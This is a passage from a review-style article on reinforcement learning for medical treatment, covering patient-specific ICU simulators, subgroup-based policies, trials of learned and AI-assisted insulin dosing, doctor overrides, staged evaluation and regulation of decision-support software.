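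Chen and Marrero's simulator can't show what happens when patients respond differently to the same dose. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tests such differences in intensive care, mainly for sepsis. It fits a separate simulator to each of 770 patient records, using a neural network guided by simple equations for oxygen, lactate and other measurements, so the same treatment can have different effects in different simulated patients.

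The researchers grouped patients whose simulators predicted one another well. Each cluster had ten patients for training and one for testing, which gave 70 test patients. They compared policies trained on the test patient's own simulator, on the training patients in the same cluster, or on the training patients from all clusters. Each policy made 20 decisions about oxygen, fluids and vasopressors over 96 hours, either at fixed intervals or at times it chose. The score measures organ failure, so lower is better. High lactate can mean that tissues aren't getting enough blood.

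| Policy trained on | Final organ-failure score, fixed timing | Final score, flexible timing | Time with lactate below the limit, fixed | Time below the limit, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test patient | 5.63 | 5.87 | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| The patient's cluster | 6.61 | 6.55 | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| All training patients | 7.34 | 7.28 | 89.2% | 89.4% |

Cluster policies achieved about half the improvement of individual policies. With fixed timing, they had a better final score than the population policy in 50 of the 70 patients. With flexible timing, they improved the average score but kept lactate below the safety limit for slightly less of the time.

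The advantage of clusters was less consistent when programs learned from fixed records. In a test on ten patients, the cluster version of a deep Q-network beat the population version in all ten. The cluster version of a more cautious method did so in only four, and with ordinary conservative Q-learning the cluster policy was worse on average. Limiting training to similar patients also leaves fewer patients to learn from, which affects some methods more than others.

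These results probably overstate what a hospital could achieve. The individual policy was trained and tested on the same simulator, and Wang and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. The clusters have a similar advantage, because assigning a test patient to one required a simulator built from that patient's whole record, which a doctor doesn't have when treatment begins.

Some of the differences between simulators may also be noise. Networks fitted separately to short patient records would differ even if all the patients responded identically, and a policy tailored to each network would appear to help. Wang and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no repeated treatment periods like those in the Swedish hypertension trial, and they caution that their simulators can't establish how a patient would have responded to a different treatment. The score also counts vasopressor use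 as a sign of organ failure, so a policy can improve it directly by giving less of the drug.

### When similar scores select different people

Grouping patients by characteristics known before treatment is more practical, but there are many ways to do it. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* compared several methods on two US health datasets, including k-means, a method that gave patients partial membership of several groups, and one that modelled the groups as overlapping bell curves. None of these used outcomes to form the groups. For comparison, the researchers built groups with a decision tree that used a causal forest's predictions of who would benefit.

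The researchers formed and ranked the groups on one part of the data, then used a doubly robust estimate on the rest. Each policy could choose 70% of eligible people for a hypothetical change, such as no longer being obese. The table shows the estimated share of people who would have the outcome after the change.

| Hypothetical change | Outcome | Groups formed by similarity | Groups formed by predicted benefit |
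|---|---|---|---|
| Obese to not obese | Diabetes | 20.1–24.1% | 23.7% |
| High to lower blood sugar | Diabetes | 26.5–27.0% | 27.9% |
| Smoking history to none | Sleep disturbance | 22.5–23.2% | 23.2% |

No method was significantly better than another. The model of overlapping bell curves had the best estimate for obesity, the partial-membership method for blood sugar and k-means for smoking. Searching for groups with a large predicted benefit was not consistently better than grouping similar people.

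Yet policies with nearly the same score selected different people. For smoking, the Jaccard index between the partial-membership and bell-curve policies, which is the number of people selected by both divided by the number selected by either, was 0.506. Two policies that each picked 70% of people at random would have an expected index of 0.49 / 0.91 = 0.54, so the two methods agreed on whom to select no more than chance would predict.

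The choice of safety check also affected whom the policy selected. One check required strong evidence that a group would benefit before the policy could select anyone from it. No group met this requirement for blood sugar, so the policy changed nothing. The other check combined information across groups and led to the same selections as using no check.

These changes aren't treatments, because a doctor can't prescribe the absence of obesity or erase a history of smoking. The study also considers a single decision rather than years of treatment, so its estimates provide little information about the benefit of a blood-pressure policy. Its finding about grouping is more relevant to Chen and Marrero's method, which they acknowledge depends on how they form the groups. They varied the tolerance, the penalty and the mixing weights, but reported no results for other groupings. A different grouping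 could change a patient's reference and therefore the recommended treatment.

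## Trials of learned insulin dosing in patients

Simulators and past records can't show what happens when doctors use a learned policy to help treat patients. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a learned insulin dosing policy in 16 hospital patients in Shanghai. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L within five days, but the trial had no comparison group. Randomised trials have since found that other AI systems did about as well as experienced doctors, though they don't appear to use reinforcement learning.

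### A policy trained on a model of the patient

Wang and colleagues' system, RL-DITR, learned from the hospital records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment. The researchers divided each day into seven periods: before and after each meal, and bedtime. They then trained a neural network, the patient model, to predict what follows each dose:

(s′, r) = f(s, a)

Here s is the patient's current state, a is an insulin dose of 1 to 40 units, s′ is the state in the next period and r is the reward. The patient model is a simulator, like those used for hypertension, but it is built from records instead of published equations. The effects it predicts for a dose can therefore reflect doctors' reasons for choosing that dose rather than what the dose does.

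The model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in the internal test set and 2.28 mmol/L in the external one. That is a large error for a target range of 3.9–10.0 mmol/L, because a patient with a predicted level of 6.0 mmol/L could easily have hypoglycaemia.

The reward depends on each glucose reading. The published formula seems to have a misplaced bracket, because as printed (with natural logarithms) it gives −1 at every level. With the bracket in its usual place, it gives these values:

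| Glucose, mmol/L | Reward |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | −1 |
| 3.8 | −1 |
| 3.9 | 0 |
| 6.2 | 1 |
| 10.0 | 0 |
| 12.2 or higher | −1 |

The reward penalizes a dangerous reading of 2.5 no more than a mild low of 3.8 or a high of 13. Zhao warns against representing strict clinical limits only as negative rewards, because a program can then break them when gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. Under this reward, a program could allow an occasional severe low in exchange for more time near 6.2.

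A second network, the policy, chooses the doses. Its training minimises the sum of three terms:

loss = loss on recorded treatment + loss on simulated treatment + difference from doctors' doses

The first two terms favour doses followed by high rewards, and the third trains the policy to imitate doctors. Imitation helps keep doses within normal practice, but good results then can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The discount factor is 0.9 per period, so a reading at the same time tomorrow counts about 48% as much as one now. RL-DITR therefore plans mainly for the next day or two, whereas the hypertension models plan for ten years or more.

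### How its doses compared with doctors'

Wang and colleagues asked 15 doctors to choose insulin doses for 40 past patients, then compared the doctors' doses and those of the RL-DITR system with the doses of three diabetes specialists. RL-DITR's doses differed from the specialists' by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience, and 0.95 for senior doctors.

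The specialists came from Zhongshan Hospital, which also supplied training records, so the system may have done well partly by learning that hospital's habits. At another hospital, specialists compared its plans with those of the treating doctors without knowing which was which. They preferred the system's plan in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. The reviewers were consistent, but their preferences don't show which plan would have controlled glucose better.

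### Sixteen patients for five days

The 16 patients in the trial had an average HbA1c of 8.8%. RL-DITR recommended their insulin doses, and a doctor confirmed or rejected the recommendations twice a day. The patients ate standard hospital meals, and their other diabetes drugs stayed the same.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose in finger-prick tests | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
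| Time at 3.9–10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Time with low glucose stayed at 17 to 19 minutes a day, which is encouraging given how much average glucose fell. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the researchers defined as a glucose level below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode requiring another person's help. With only 16 patients, however, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would have such an episode runs from 0 to about 21%.

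The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the system contributed anything beyond ordinary hospital care. When they planned it, Wang and colleagues assumed that doctors adjusting insulin would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11, and the observed fall was also 2.5. The paper describes the patients as blinded, but the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Insulin Titration System Based on Deep Learning* lists the trial as open-label. Even if the patients were blinded, that would not make up for the lack of a comparison group.

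Hospital meals also made the task easier. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* explains that meals high in fat or protein can raise glucose later and for longer than their carbohydrate content suggests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a version for use outside hospital would need to account for diet and exercise.

### Randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing

Chen, Chen and colleagues saw an even larger fall in glucose without reinforcement learning (*Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, 2023). In their trial of 23 hospital patients, which also had no comparison group, daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L. Their best model used XGBoost, a supervised learning method that learns from labelled examples to predict the right answer.

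Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) then ran a randomised trial of a system called iNCDSS, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They don't name its algorithm but cite Chen and colleagues' paper for it, so the system probably used supervised learning too. They assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to either doses recommended by the system and confirmed by doctors, or doses chosen by specialists with more than ten years' experience.

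The trial tested whether iNCDSS was non-inferior to the specialists, meaning not worse by more than a set margin of 6 percentage points of time in the target glucose range. Over five days, patients in the iNCDSS group spent 2.7 points more time in range (confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), so iNCDSS was non-inferior but was not shown to be better. Glucose was slightly low (3.0–3.9 mmol/L) for 3.3% of the time with iNCDSS and 3.1% with the specialists. Neither group had a severe low.

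*A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studied mealtime insulin doses calculated from sensor readings and supervised by doctors. The University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes a 16-week randomised trial in which people received weekly advice based on the previous two weeks of readings.

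| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Time in range with the system | Time in range in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 119 | Doctors' doses | 72.4% | 71.2% |
| Ying and colleagues | 149 | Specialists' doses | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| University of Virginia | 30 | Self-monitoring | 75.3%, up from 54.1% | 55.3%, up from 50.2% |

The gain in the Virginia trial was 16 percentage points larger with the algorithm than without it. But people in the comparison group checked their own blood sugar to adjust their doses, so the continuous monitor may explain part of the difference. Novo Nordisk, which makes the insulin used in the trial, provided funding. Neither Liu and colleagues nor the university describes the algorithm as reinforcement learning.

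*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, including the one by Ying and colleagues, found in a search up to July 2026. In describing the systems, it mentions neural networks, reasoning from past cases and guideline-based rules, but not reinforcement learning. The review is not exhaustive, since it omits the trial by Liu and colleagues.

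In one trial in the review, a voice assistant adjusted insulin using fixed rules that doctors had approved. Within eight weeks, 81.3% of its users reached their glucose target, compared with 25.0% of patients under standard care. The assistant changed each person's dose an average of 7.3 times, versus 1.6 times under standard care, so frequent adjustment may explain much of the benefit. To show that learning helps, researchers should compare a learned policy with a simple rule that changes doses equally often.

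Reinforcement learning has also had a small test outside hospital. In *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) used it to adjust mealtime doses for 15 adults with type 1 diabetes over 16 weeks. Time with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L fell from 5.3% to 1.8% after high-fat meals and from 5.3% to 1.4% after meals followed by exercise. This trial had no comparison group either, and the researchers call for randomised trials. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* describes such systems as emerging research tools rather than an established part of care.

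Tundra Space's *Validation of Insulin Dose Prediction Model Based on Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* lists a trial at Sun Yat-sen University, with results still to come, that compares doctors with a neural network in dosing insulin for patients on pumps. The network predicts doses from sequences of past data, so the trial won't show whether reinforcement learning improves dosing.

### Why a hypertension trial is harder

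Insulin acts within hours, sensors measure its effect continuously, and a doctor can correct a poor dose the same day. Ying and colleagues could therefore plan a useful trial with 142 people and five days of treatment, but only because they measured glucose, which is a marker. Five days of better glucose control doesn't show that patients will have fewer heart attacks or less kidney damage.

Researchers could also test a hypertension policy fairly quickly by using blood pressure as a marker. Suppose a policy lowers blood pressure by an extra 3.1 mm Hg, the gain from personalised drug choice in the Swedish trial, and so prevents about 6% of major cardiovascular events. The table shows how many people a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting each effect, assuming a standard deviation of 15 mm Hg between patients and an event rate of 2% a year.

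| Outcome | Expected difference | People needed | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 3.1 mm Hg | About 740 | A few months |
| Major cardiovascular events | 6% fewer | About 89,000 | Five years |

The smaller trial might be enough for a policy that only chooses between well-tested drugs. It would not be enough for a policy like the one from Garcia and colleagues, because a few months of readings can't show whether low-risk people gain enough to justify decades of treatment.

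Garcia, Marrero, Song, Oh and their colleagues tested their hypertension policies only in simulators or on past records. The HYPERMARKER trial of machine-learning advice is closer to a test in practice, but it covers only blood pressure. Zhao says prospective evaluations are scarce across healthcare.

### What a trial tests when doctors can override

Doctors adopted 90.2% of RL-DITR's recommendations during the trial and rejected the rest. The results therefore reflect decisions by both the system and the doctors, which Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. Testing this joint policy is appropriate if doctors will supervise the system in the same way later, but it provides much less evidence about how safe the system would be on its own.

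Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommended doses would cause severe hypoglycaemia, and that doctors reject 98 doses, including 18 of the dangerous ones, and replace them with safe doses. The trial would record two severe episodes, but the system would have caused 20 without supervision. Even when doctors accept more than 90% of recommendations, the ones they reject can include most of the dangerous doses.

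High acceptance is also hard to interpret. In an earlier bedside study of 40 recommended treatment plans, adoption rose to 77.5% after doctors had worked with RL-DITR for at least two weeks. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust. In Ying and colleagues' trial, doctors accepted 752 of 760 recommendations. The doses may have been good, or the doctors may have shown automation bias, the tendency to stop checking a computer that is usually right. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding unsafe doses to a simulated review and counting how many the doctors catch.

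A trial can underestimate a policy's value if patients reject many of its recommended doses. In one trial that Rodrigues and colleagues describe, people with type 1 diabetes accepted 78.7% of the doses from an adaptive calculator and 93.5% of those from an ordinary one. The adaptive calculator didn't improve time in range. Its advice may have been no better, or people may not have followed it often enough to benefit.

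How well overrides protect patients depends on who checks the doses. Ying and colleagues ran their trial in specialised diabetes wards, where doctors may be better than those elsewhere at spotting a poor dose. Decentrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* lists a randomised trial planned for 140 patients in general wards, which would better test how such a system works without specialists.

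Zhao recommends specifying in advance when doctors can override a policy and how researchers will analyse the overrides. Studies should also record how the system presents its advice and how quickly doctors respond. Overrides also affect later training, because if doctors accept almost all of the system's advice, future records will contain few alternatives to its choices and researchers will have little evidence for improving it.

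### From silent running to routine use

Zhao orders the evidence for a policy in six steps. Later steps depend on the earlier ones but can't replace them.

| Step | Main question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, treatments and reward make clinical sense? | The reward treats all low glucose readings alike |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | The records omit frailty |
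| Estimation | Does the policy appear better than current care? | Few patients received the recommended treatment |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | The benefit disappears if drugs are more burdensome |
| Prospective evaluation | Does the policy help in practice? | Doctors ignore the advice |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Does the benefit last? | The patients or the guideline change |

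For a hypertension policy, the fifth step could start with silent running, in which the program makes recommendations for current patients but nobody treating them sees its advice. Researchers could check whether the program receives up-to-date readings, recommends drugs that a patient can't tolerate, or differs from doctors' decisions unusually often. Silent running can't show whether the policy helps patients because it doesn't change anyone's treatment.

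In a limited rollout, a few doctors would then see the recommendations and approve each one. The program might begin with easily reversed decisions, such as a small dose increase, and leave treatment decisions for frail patients to their doctors. Zhao argues that uncertainty should affect what a system does. When the evidence is weak, it could request another blood-pressure reading or make no recommendation.

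A controlled trial comes next, and randomising whole clinics has an advantage over randomising patients. A doctor who sees the program's advice for one patient may start treating others the same way, which would reduce the difference between the groups. The drawback is that patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each adds less information. The required number of people rises by a factor of

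1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clinics. With 100 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 2.98. The blood-pressure trial in the earlier example would then need about 2,200 people in 22 clinics instead of 740 people.

Before the trial starts, researchers should set stopping rules for vulnerable groups as well as for the whole trial, based on early harms such as fainting, kidney injury and high potassium. Even a large difference in a small subgroup may not be statistically significant. In Ying and colleagues' results, patients who took only long-acting insulin had a time in range of 78.6% with the system and 65.0% with the specialists, but this gap of almost 14 points wasn't statistically significant.

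Zhao recommends monitoring a system after a successful trial by tracking the treatments it suggests, results by subgroup, overrides and changes in data quality. A large change should lead to a review, a new evaluation or a rollback, in which the clinic withdraws the system or returns to an earlier version. A guideline revision like the one in 2025 would be a good reason to recheck a hypertension policy, because it changes the care the policy has to improve on.

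### Rules for software that advises on treatment

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, and not analyse medical images or certain signals. A neural network that only displays a dose would have difficulty meeting the review condition. For regulated devices, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes, which allows a company to retrain a model within agreed limits.

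The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally places software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm an error could cause. Devices in these classes need an outside assessment before sale. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, added requirements for such devices, including risk management and human oversight, starting in August 2027, though the European Commission later proposed a delay.

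In a state pilot in Utah, a company's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medications for chronic conditions. Doctors review an initial batch of renewals in each drug class before the AI renews drugs in that class on its own. The pilot provides no evidence about reinforcement learning, because renewing a prescription is a different task from learning which treatment to choose. But if doctors similarly stopped reviewing a learned insulin policy's doses after an initial batch, trials in which they could reject each dose would no longer be enough to show that the policy was safe.
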